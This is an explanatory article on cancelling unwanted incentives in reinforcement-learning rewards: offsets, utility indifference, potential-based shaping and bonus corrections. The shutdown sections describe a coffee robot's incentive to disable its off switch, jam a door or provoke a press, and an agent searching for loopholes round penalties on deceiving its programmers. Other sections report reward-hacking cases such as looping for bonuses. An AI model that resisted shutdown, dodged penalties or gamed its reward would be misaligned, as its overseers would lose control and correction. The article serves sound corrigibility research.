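# Cancelling one incentive in an agent's reward while keeping the others

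## What does it mean to cancel one incentive and keep the rest?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, designers choose a numerical reward and a program, called an agent, works out which behaviour collects the most of it. The agent does this by trial and error or by planning. It has an incentive to do anything that raises its total reward, including things the designers never asked for. For example, a machine that gets no reward while switched off gains by blocking its off switch, and a system rewarded for clicks gains by making its users' clicks easier to predict.

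Designers could replace the whole reward with a better one. A narrower repair is to find the one gain that motivates the unwanted behavior, change the reward to cancel that gain, and leave the agent's other incentives unchanged. We call any such change an offset. Versions of the idea appear in robotics, the theory of machine shutdown and work on recommender systems, often under different names but with a small shared vocabulary.

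### Rewards, policies and values

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook defines that vocabulary in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent is in a state, s, which includes everything about the past that still affects the future. The agent takes an action, a, and the environment then returns a new state and a reward, R, which is a single number. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and a policy, π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

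The agent maximises a sum of rewards, usually a discounted one:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step counts for 8.1 at the start. With γ at 0, the agent is myopic, meaning that only the reward for the present action counts.

Because outcomes are uncertain, the agent judges its options by the expected sum, which weights each possible total by its probability. If totals of 10 and 0 are equally likely, the expected sum is 5. The value of a state, V(s), is the total the agent can expect from there under a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. Much of the AI safety literature uses expected utility instead. The arithmetic is the same, but a utility can be assigned to a whole history at once, while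 rewards usually arrive step by step.

The textbook also advises designers to use the reward to specify what they want the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. For example, they should reward a chess program for winning but not for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures may find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game.

### Ends, means and side effects

A chess program rewarded only for winning will still capture pieces whenever captures help it win. Similarly, an agent can have a reason to stay switched on even if it gets no reward for survival itself, because being switched off would prevent it from earning its other rewards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The paper uses the remark to counter the view that a machine has no reason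 to resist being switched off unless somebody programs self-preservation into it.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for telling a means from a side effect. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good, provided the outcome had been guaranteed under that action too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would have left the garage standing if the money had been coming anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, even though he knew it would burn, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues also apply the test to a coffee-fetching robot. They find that it intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist switch-off,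 because it could skip any of these steps that was sure to happen without it.

An agent has an incentive to affect something when doing so would raise its expected reward. It can also affect things without having an incentive to. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) formalize this distinction as the instrumental control incentive, which requires a causal path from the agent's decision, through the thing affected, to the reward. They exclude side effects, even those that every best policy produces.

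An offset can cancel an agent's incentive to seek influence over something, but it doesn't prevent harm the agent causes through carelessness. Bob gains nothing from the loss of Alice's car, so there is no incentive to cancel. Her car is safe only if somebody charges Bob for its loss or takes away the gain from the insurance.

### The coffee robot

For example, a robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching coffee. There is a 50% chance that someone presses its shutdown button first, and then it gets 0. It can disable the button beforehand, which reduces its reward by 1.

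If it leaves the button alone, it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If it disables the button, it gets the coffee for certain and expects 10 − 1 = 9. The strength of the incentive is the difference, 4. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure incentives the same way, as the gap in value between one option and the next best.)

The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty whenever the robot disables the button. A penalty of 3 reduces the value of disabling it to 6, which is still more than the 5 the robot gets by leaving it alone. A penalty of 5 reduces the value to 4, so the robot leaves the button alone.

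Now suppose the robot could also jam the door of the room where the button is, which would reduce its reward by 2. The penalty applies only to disabling the button. Jamming the door is worth 8, so the robot does it.

The other repair is to reward the robot for shutting down. A reward of 10 makes shutdown worth as much as coffee, so leaving the button alone is worth 10 whether or not the button is pressed. Disabling the button is still worth 9 and jamming the door 8, so both are allowed but worth less than leaving the button alone. The shutdown reward has to be the right size, though. If it is 12, leaving the button alone is worth 11, and a robot that can provoke a press, say by behaving alarmingly, expects 11½ from doing so if the provocation lowers its total by ½.

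| Reward scheme | Leave the button alone | Disable it (cost 1) | Jam the door (cost 2) | Provoke a press (cost ½) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 9 | 8 | −½ | Disable |
| Penalty of 3 for disabling | 5 | 6 | 8 | −½ | Jam the door |
| Penalty of 5 for disabling | 5 | 4 | 8 | −½ | Jam the door |
| Payment of 10 on shutdown | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9½ | Leave alone |
| Payment of 12 on shutdown | 11 | 9 | 8 | 11½ | Provoke a press |

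A penalty lowers the agent's reward for some ways of getting a gain but leaves the gain in place, whereas an offset changes the payoffs so that no route, listed or not, produces the gain.

These results are not specific to shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online tutorial, shows the same results with a casino example. A gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 has expected winnings of $55. The gambler should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 if the chance of winning it rises to 75 per cent, because the expected winnings rise to $70. If both outcomes instead pay $100, the gambler no longer has a reason to pay for different odds. Raising the chance of one outcome to 75 per cent while cutting the other's prize to $90 would reduce the expected winnings from $100 to $97.50.

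Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove the general version for a shutdown button. Even if an action loses the agent some reward, the agent will prefer it if it makes a press less likely and the shutdown payoff is low enough, or if it makes a press more likely and the payoff is high enough. Soares and colleagues add that the match need not be exact when tampering loses the agent a lot of reward. In the coffee example, if every way of changing the odds of a press loses the agent at least 1 unit of reward, any compensating reward from 8 to 12 removes the incentive to tamper. That range narrows towards 10 as the loss from tampering shrinks, which is a reason to expect a smaller margin for error with more capable agents.

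The payment of 10 works at any chance of a press, because the robot gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed. The penalty of 5 does not. If the chance of a press rises from one half to nine tenths, leaving the button alone under the penalty is worth only 1, while disabling it is still worth 4, so the penalty fails when people are most likely to press the button. Both methods fail if the coffee is worth 20 and the chance of a press is one half. Disabling the button is then worth 14 under the penalty, compared with 10 for leaving it alone, and 19 under the payment, compared with 15. To keep working, an offset must change with what the agent currently expects to earn. Utility indifference, the method of using such payments so that the agent does not care whether the event happens, has a formula for this.

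### What a penalty leaves running

The jammed door is a simple example of an argument that Soares and colleagues make against penalties in general. They consider an agent whose goal differs from the one its programmers intended, and which gains if the programmers believe that all is well. Penalties for deception, manipulation, and blocking the shutdown button don't remove that gain, so the agent still has reason to look for some exotic way of influencing the programmers' beliefs that falls outside the definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues argue that programmers who build a system that searches for ways to harm them have already made a mistake, even if they are confident that the search will fail. They compare such a system to a toaster that burns the bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

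Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an online encyclopedia entry, names the pattern and illustrates it with a long imaginary example. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and it plans to administer heroin. When they penalise heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one, then building a separate machine to administer the drug, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign. Each time, the AI settles on the option closest to its old plan that the latest rule doesn't cover.

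The story is invented, and it needs conditions that do not always hold. According to Arbital, the agent must be searching for whatever brings about its goal, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the near neighbours of the forbidden option, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value in that domain. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition. Someone who wants a program to stay out of the centre square only needs to penalise that square, because anybody can check the other eight and see that none of them amounts to playing the centre. The second condition also fails for a robot that can interfere only through one switch.

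In the discussion under the entry, a commenter agrees with the basic argument but doubts that anyone will ever build a system that maximises something and rules out the bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the approach so plainly will not work. That may be true for a superhuman planner, but penalties are widely used in ordinary machine learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe adding a weighted penalty to the training objective as common practice for safety, fairness and size requirements. The penalties they discuss apply to a measured quantity, such as the share of a network's parameters in use, so they are not concerned about loopholes in a list, but they find other problems.

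One problem with penalties is that they need tuning. A penalty sets how heavily the requirement counts against the task, and the designer then has to find out what level of compliance results. In one case they reproduce, cutting a network to half its parameters took seven full training runs with different penalties. Another problem is that the right penalty may not exist. In their small example, the goal is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the x at which sin x equals the limit. If a penalty of c times sin x replaces the limit, no value of c gives that solution. Every c below 1 sends x to π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 sends x to 0, which gives up the task to obey a far stricter rule than intended.

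Ramirez and colleagues say that a penalty is appropriate when a requirement is a soft preference, meaning one the designers would trade for enough of something else. They add that when the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms) and the designers know the right coefficient, the intended solution is among the best solutions to the penalized problem. Together with the tic-tac-toe case, this suggests that a penalty is good enough when the designers can list every route or measure the thing itself, they know how large the gain is, and an occasional violation would not be a disaster. None of these three conditions holds for the shutdown of a capable agent.

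The offset of 10 covers every route to shutdown, including doors, buttons and routes nobody has thought of, so designers don't have to list them. They still have to define "shutdown", which Soares and colleagues regard as a hard problem in its own right. For example, should a machine halfway through constructing a building stop immediately? Even so, defining the event is usually a shorter task than listing every route.

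### Three kinds of change

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe several of these methods in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* and give two general reasons for using them. The methods are simple enough to apply to a reward too complicated for anyone to understand, and the resulting indifference should persist in an agent far more capable than the people controlling it. In the wider literature, offsets change the reward in three main ways.

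**Adding a term that doesn't change the agent's choices.** Designers often want to reward progress, as with the captured chess pieces, without giving the agent a reason to pursue those rewards for their own sake. If the coffee robot gets 1 for entering the kitchen, it can keep earning reward by going in and out. If it also loses 1 for leaving, the round trip earns nothing, discounting aside. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalised this method in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They assigned each state a number, called its potential, added the change in potential to the agent's reward as it moves between states, and showed that this leaves the best policy unchanged.

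**Equalising two outcomes**, as the payment of 10 does, is useful when the agent might otherwise try to cause or prevent an event, such as someone pressing its button or changing its goals.

**One method computes the reward as if some influence had not happened.** The agent can still exert the influence, but the reward ignores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and is later rewarded for serving drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. They make the drinks reward depend instead on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Handing out extra wristbands cannot change that. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender system that has an incentive to shift its users' opinions because it is rewarded for actual clicks. They would reward it instead for the clicks that a separately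 trained model predicts, so that it gets no reward for shifting opinions. However, the model must predict what users would have clicked with their original opinions, and training it on data from users whom earlier posts have already influenced would bring that influence into its predictions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own.

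## Which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A learning agent that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before first reaching it. Designers speed this up by adding smaller rewards for steps in the right direction, which is called shaping. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) compares it to teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. The owner can drop each reward once the dog has learned that step. Parr doubts that such constant adjustment is practical for robots, and an agent with a fixed reward function can keep collecting the small rewards forever.

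Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Parr describes a robot footballer that gets a reward for touching the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

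Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in one corner and got a reward for reaching the opposite one. When they added a reward of 1 for every move right or down, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it learned to step back and collect the same reward again.

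### A loop worth more than the goal

For example, suppose an agent starts at A and can move to B. From B it can go back to A or go on to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. With γ at 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 9 from A, because the reward comes on the second step and is discounted once.

Now add a bonus of 3 for entering B. Finishing is worth 3 + 9 = 12. But an agent that goes back and forth forever collects 3 on every other step, which is worth

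3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8.

The best policy is now never to finish. A bonus below about 2.1 would not have changed the best policy, because finishing would still beat looping. That limit falls to about 0.2 when γ is 0.99, and with no discounting any positive bonus makes looping better.

The potentials of Ng and colleagues avoid this, because the agent pays for leaving B. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the reward they add for a move from s to a next state s′ is

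F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If B has a potential of 3, and A and the goal each have a potential of 0, moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Leaving B in either direction adds 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. A round trip from A to B and back therefore adds 2.7 + 0.9 × (−3) = 0. Going from A through B to the goal is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9, the same as without the added rewards.

| Added reward | Finish from A | Loop forever from A | Finish from B | From B, go back to A once, then finish |
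|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Bonus of 3 for entering B | 12 | 15.8 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Potential of 3 on B | 9 | 0 | 7 | 5.1 |

The potential lowers the value of both options at B by 3. The gap between them is still 1.9, so the agent makes the same choice.

### Why the added rewards cancel

The same thing happens in every environment, because the added rewards telescope: each one cancels part of the one before. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

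[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent cannot change that state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

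*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the analogy with physics that gave the potential its name. The potential energy a hiker gains on a mountain depends on the heights of the start and finish, not on the path between them. Likewise, the total that a potential-based term adds depends only on the first and last states.

Ng and colleagues prove the result for individual actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting in the best possible way afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a value into the next reward and the discounted value of what follows:

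Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the new reward, R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. So the new best values are the old ones minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) depends only on the state, the values of all actions in a state change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

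The identity holds for any policy, not just the best one. A policy that falls short of the best by 0.5 under the original reward still falls short by 0.5 under the new one. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

The mathematics is older than its use in machine learning. According to *Reward Shaping*, online course notes updated in 2025, Porteus established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method. He also described changes to an environment's transition probabilities that leave the best policy the same.

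The added reward cancels only if it uses the agent's own discount factor. Parr mentions that people sometimes skip the discount and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This gives the agent an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, a bonus for being in states with high potential. In the loop example, the extra is 0.3 for each visit to B, too little to make the agent loop. If B had a potential of more than about 21, the extra would exceed 2.1 and the agent would loop again.

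### When the task ends

Many tasks do end, and in those γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero. The agent usually has some control over where and when it finishes, and therefore over this leftover reward.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses between two goals, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. If the designers attach a potential of 1,000 to the first goal and 10 to the second, and there is no discounting, the agent receives 1,000 for reaching the first and only 110 for reaching the second. Grześ fixes this by requiring the potential to be zero at every state where the task ends. For tasks of fixed length, the course notes use an equivalent remedy, subtracting the final state's potential from the agent's last reward.

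With discounting, giving every ending the same potential isn't enough to keep the best behaviour unchanged. If every ending has a potential of 5, an agent that finishes at step T keeps 5γᵀ, which is larger when T is smaller, so the agent has a new incentive to finish early.

The rule also explains why a flat reward for every time step is harmless in some tasks but not in others. Suppose the designers add 2 per step with γ at 0.9. In a task that never ends, this is a potential-based term in which every state has a potential of −20, since 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. But the task in the loop example can end, and its end state must have a potential of zero, so the flat reward doesn't fit the formula. The flat reward makes looping forever worth 20 and finishing worth 12.8, so the agent never finishes.

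For the undiscounted case, Ng and colleagues also assume that every policy eventually reaches an end state, because otherwise the total reward might grow without limit.

### What changes during learning

A potential-based term leaves the best policy unchanged, so the reason to add one is to help the agent find that policy sooner. Ng and colleagues point out that the ideal potential for a state is its true value under the best policy, V*(s). With that potential, every state's value under the best policy becomes zero once the term is added. The best action then brings an expected reward of zero at each step and any worse action brings less, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead.

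People training an agent don't know V* in advance, but they can often estimate it roughly. In one test problem, an agent crosses a grid and loses 1 per step. Each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, so a move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average. The potential was therefore set to minus the distance divided by 0.8, which gives a square five steps from the goal a potential of −6.25.

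Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that adding such a term is equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates. In Q-learning, a standard training method, the agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted estimated value of the best next action.

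Wiewiora compares a learner that gets the potential-based term as extra reward with one that gets no extra reward but whose estimates for each state start out higher by that state's potential, Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount, because the higher starting estimates contribute the same γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that the other learner receives as reward. The two sets of estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Almost all methods of choosing actions in reinforcement learning depend only on the differences between the estimates for actions in the same state, so the two learners behave identically under these methods.

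A bad potential is therefore like a bad first guess, which the agent eventually corrects through experience, though sometimes slowly. Wiewiora notes that if the agent's initial estimates are too low, the time it needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If the estimates are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially.

The potential may also change while the agent learns, for instance because a program is revising it automatically. Devlin and Kudenko prove in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) that the guarantee still holds if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the one that state had when the agent arrived. If B has a potential of 3 when the agent enters and 5 by the time the agent leaves, the agent must still lose 3 on leaving, or the gain and loss will not cancel. The proof doesn't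 require the potential to settle, although some researchers had believed that it must do so before the agent's policy can.

Wiewiora's equivalence fails when the potential changes during learning, because initial estimates cannot include later changes. An agent with a changing potential may therefore explore differently from one that started with good estimates. For a single agent under the usual convergence conditions, this affects how the agent learns but not the behaviour it finally learns.

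### Several agents

When several agents share an environment, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual counterpart of a best policy is then a Nash equilibrium, which assigns each agent a policy such that no agent can gain by changing only its own.

Potential-based terms leave these equilibria unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) prove this in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, using the same telescoping sum. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, every policy open to an agent loses the same Φ(s₀), so its best responses don't change. Agents can have different potentials, or none. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) prove both this result and its converse in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, showing that any other form of added reward changes the equilibria in at least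 one game.

But a game can have several equilibria, and the added reward can affect which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a two-agent game. One agent first chooses between a safe option with a reward of 9 and a risky one. If it takes the risk, both agents pick a or b, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on a or on b. Mismatching is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better to play safe.

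Each version ran 100 times for 100,000 episodes. Agents without any added reward learned to match in 72% of cases. This rose to 100% with potentials that encouraged matching and fell to 0% with potentials that encouraged mismatching. In the second case, the agents settled on the safe option, one of the original equilibria, instead of learning to mismatch. Only plain bonuses led agents to mismatch, which they did consistently when they got 30 for entering the mismatch state and smaller bonuses for the states before it.

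Grześ uses the same game to show that the rule about endings matters here too. If the mismatch state ends the game and keeps a large enough potential, mismatching becomes a new equilibrium. Without discounting, any potential above 20 is enough, because mismatching then gives more reward than the 10 for matching.

The guarantee is weaker when there are several agents. The added reward can't create a new stable outcome, but it can move the agents from a good one to a worse one. In a single-agent problem, it would only delay learning the best behaviour.

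### No other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward F does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward, adding F changes the best policy.

The proof constructs such an environment from three states. The agent can go from the first state to the last directly or through a middle state. If the added term F is potential-based, with a potential of zero on the last state, it adds the same total on both routes. If F is not potential-based, there are states for which it adds more on one route than on the other, by some amount Δ. Suppose it adds more on the detour. The proof then sets the original reward to Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the detour, so the direct route is better by Δ/2 without F and the detour is better by Δ/2 with it. Lu and colleagues use a version of this construction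 for games.

An agent at A can go directly to the end for a reward of 1.5, or go through B for a reward of 0. Adding the bonus of 3 for entering B makes the second route worth 3, so the best policy changes from the direct route to the one through B, even though this environment has no loop.

The converse applies to designers who cannot rule out any environment. In a particular environment, other bonuses can still leave the best policy unchanged, as the bonus of 2 did in the loop example. Ng and colleagues say that other changes may be safe under "further assumptions" about the environment, and Harutyunyan and colleagues add the same qualification in a footnote. The 1999 proof requires allowing for the possibility that any action might lead from any state to any other, including, on a grid, a single move from one corner to the opposite corner.

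Designers usually know more than that. They may know that an agent on a grid can only move to neighbouring squares, but not where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that this sort of knowledge doesn't make any other added rewards safe. Their theorem lets designers rule out as many moves as they like, provided that whenever two different next states are possible from the same state, it is also possible that the agent can choose between them by taking different actions. If the designers know nothing else, potential-based terms (with bounded potentials) are still the only added rewards that are safe in every remaining environment and for every original reward.

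### What knowing the environment allows

If the environment is fully known, many more changes to the reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues classify these changes in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), a study of how much an observer can learn about an agent's reward from its behaviour. The observer can learn only so much because different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour.

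They describe every change of reward that keeps the same best policies in a given environment. Attach any number Ψ(s) to each state. The new reward is acceptable if, for some choice of these numbers, every action that was originally best satisfies

E[R_new + γΨ(s′)] = Ψ(s)

and every other action gives less than Ψ(s). The numbers Ψ are then the values of the states under the new reward.

The bonus of 2 in the loop example passes this test. With Ψ(B) = 10 and Ψ(A) = 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, finishing from B gives 10 and going back gives 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. Finishing is still best, but the bonus reduces its margin from 1.9 to 0.1. If the reward for finishing were 9 instead of 10, the same bonus would fail the test and the agent would loop.

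Skalse and colleagues define another kind of change, which moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability. Adding 4 for heads and subtracting 4 for tails leaves its expected reward unchanged. But if the designers have the odds wrong and heads comes up three times in four, the expected reward rises by 4 × ¾ − 4 × ¼ = 2, which may be enough to change the agent's choice.

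Both examples are safe only as long as the designers' information is right. For a potential-based term, the only things designers need to know about the environment are the discount factor and which states end the task.

### Why a potential cannot remove an incentive

The same guarantee limits potential-based terms as offsets, because a term that leaves the best policy unchanged cannot cancel an incentive that affects that policy. In the coffee example, disabling the shutdown button is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 5. If the robot's starting state has a potential of 2, those values become 7 and 3. The difference is still 4, as it would be with any potentials the designers chose.

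Such a term can still discourage an action for a while. Suppose the state where the button is disabled has a potential of −20, there is no discounting, and the task ends with a potential of zero. The robot then loses 20 when it disables the button and gets the 20 back when it leaves that state. Early in training, it may experience only the loss and so avoid disabling the button. If it keeps trying every action, as the proofs of convergence require, it will eventually learn that disabling the button is worth 9.

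The payment of 10 on shutdown did remove the incentive to disable the button, but it breaks the rule that the potential should be zero where the task ends. Without discounting, it looks like a potential-based term with a potential of 10 in the "off" state, which ends the task, and 0 everywhere else. If the designers instead treat "off" as a state that lasts forever and follow the formula with γ = 0.9, the robot gets 9 when it is switched off and loses 1 on every later step. Those losses are worth −9 at the moment of shutdown, so they cancel the 9 and the incentive to disable the button returns.

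An offset that removes an incentive must therefore change the best policy, and the converse implies that no such offset can be right for every environment. To set its size correctly, designers need to know either how the environment works or how much total reward the agent can expect with and without the event. Many agents already estimate their expected total reward as they learn, and the offset can be calculated from those estimates.

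## Can a learning bonus be corrected so that it is not pursued for itself?

A potential-based term requires a potential, and many useful bonuses don't come with one. Novelty bonuses are the main example. Random network distillation (RND), a common version, trains one network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and gives the agent a bonus that grows with the prediction error. The error is large in places the agent has rarely seen, so the agent explores.

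An agent with a learning bonus can also get stuck. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which an agent received a bonus for going where it predicted poorly what would happen. The agent found a screen of flashing random images and kept watching it. A random network distillation (RND) bonus depends on everything the agent has seen in training, so nobody can write it in advance as a difference between the potentials of two states.

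### Taking the bonus back

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed a correction that works for almost any bonus, called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). In each episode, or attempt at the task, the agent collects bonuses as usual until the last step, when it loses them all. Discounting shrinks later losses, so the amount the agent loses for each bonus has to grow by a factor of 1/γ for every step since it received that bonus.

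In the loop example, the agent gets 3 for entering B and can then finish for 10, with γ at 0.9. If it finishes on the next step, the correction subtracts 3/0.9 ≈ 3.33 from its final reward. The discounted return is then 9, the same as without a bonus. If the agent goes back to A once and collects the bonus twice, the correction subtracts 7.45 at the end and the return is 7.29, again the same as without a bonus. The agent therefore gains nothing by looping as long as the episode ends, but if it could loop forever, the correction would never be applied.

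The proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does later. At B, the agent will lose 3.33 in reward whatever it does next, so the deduction lowers the value of all its options equally. If its next action could change the size of a bonus it had already received, the deduction would differ between options and might affect its choice. RND bonuses meet this condition. "Empowerment" bonuses, which reward states where the agent has a lot of influence over what happens next, don't meet it because they depend partly on the agent's future actions.

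The bonuses are deliberately not deducted until the end of the episode. An agent that knew every bonus would be deducted would ignore them all, so bonuses help only until the agent learns this, and a late deduction slows that learning because it is hard to connect with the actions that led to it. But for a while, the delay also makes states near the end of an episode look worse than they are, because the deduction arrives there, and those are often the states an exploring agent most needs to reach. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues reduce this effect by subtracting the running average of the bonus from each bonus, so that bonuses and deductions both average about zero.

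Forbes and colleagues then generalised PBIM to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which lets designers choose when each bonus is subtracted from the agent's reward. They must subtract each bonus exactly once in total, and never before the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues proved that GRM covers all potential-based terms that preserve the best policy, and only those.

They tested both methods in DoorKey, an 8-by-8 grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. Episodes stop after 640 steps. The bonus was a constant, α, divided by the number of times the agent had visited its current position during the episode. A large α makes waiting worthwhile. With α at 0.025 and γ at 0.995, waiting one step just before the goal reduces the discounted goal reward by 0.005 but can add a bonus of 0.0125. With α at 0.005 and γ at 0.99, waiting reduces the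 goal reward by 0.01 and adds a bonus of at most 0.0025.

| Added reward | Weak bonus: training steps needed | Weak bonus: steps to goal | Strong bonus: training steps needed | Strong bonus: steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Did not learn | – |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM without averaging | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Did not learn | – |
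| GRM, repaid after 10 steps | 1.85 million | 36.8 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

The corrections helped most when the plain bonus did the most harm. With the weak bonus, the agent trained faster using the plain version than using PBIM, and its final route was only slightly longer.

The guarantee covers the best policy, not the policy that training reaches. In the table, PBIM with the strong bonus still took 13 steps more than GRM. Training also fell short of the best policy on a smaller grid, where the agent walks beside a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. Without a bonus, the agent found the shortest route in about 500 episodes. With plain RND, it took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. Forbes and colleagues trained six corrected versions for 5,000 episodes each, and only the two that subtracted each bonus one step after giving it consistently took the shortest route.

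### Advice from a person

Bonuses can also come from an adviser who knows roughly what the agent should do but can't express it as a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed an automatic conversion. While the agent learns the task, a second learner estimates a potential for each action in each state, Φ(s, a), counting the advice as a cost. Once these estimates settle, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

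The added reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), then equals the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that adding it would not change the best policy if every potential started at zero.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. The added rewards do telescope, but the term left over is the current potential, not the initial one, so the original argument is right only for the first action the agent ever takes. After that, the agent's estimate for each action includes −Φ(s, a), the total advice it expects to collect from then on. That total differs between actions, so bad advice can change the agent's choice, just as a plain bonus can.

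The original experiments used only good advice, so they didn't reveal the problem. Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a 2-by-2 grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never learned the best route, even with more exploration.

They then corrected the method by adding the current potential back whenever the agent chooses an action. This restored the best policy under bad advice, but under good advice the agent learned more slowly than with no advice, because the potential keeps changing. Suppose an action's potential was −1 when the agent received the added reward and has since fallen to −1.5. The reward raised the agent's estimate for that action by about 1, but the correction now lowers it by 1.5, so the agent avoids an action the adviser recommended.

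Behboudian and colleagues replaced the conversion with a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns two separate values for each action, one for the task and one based on the advice. It chooses actions by adding the two, with a weight on the advice value that falls steadily to zero during training. On the small grid, the agent now found the best route despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice on a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task.

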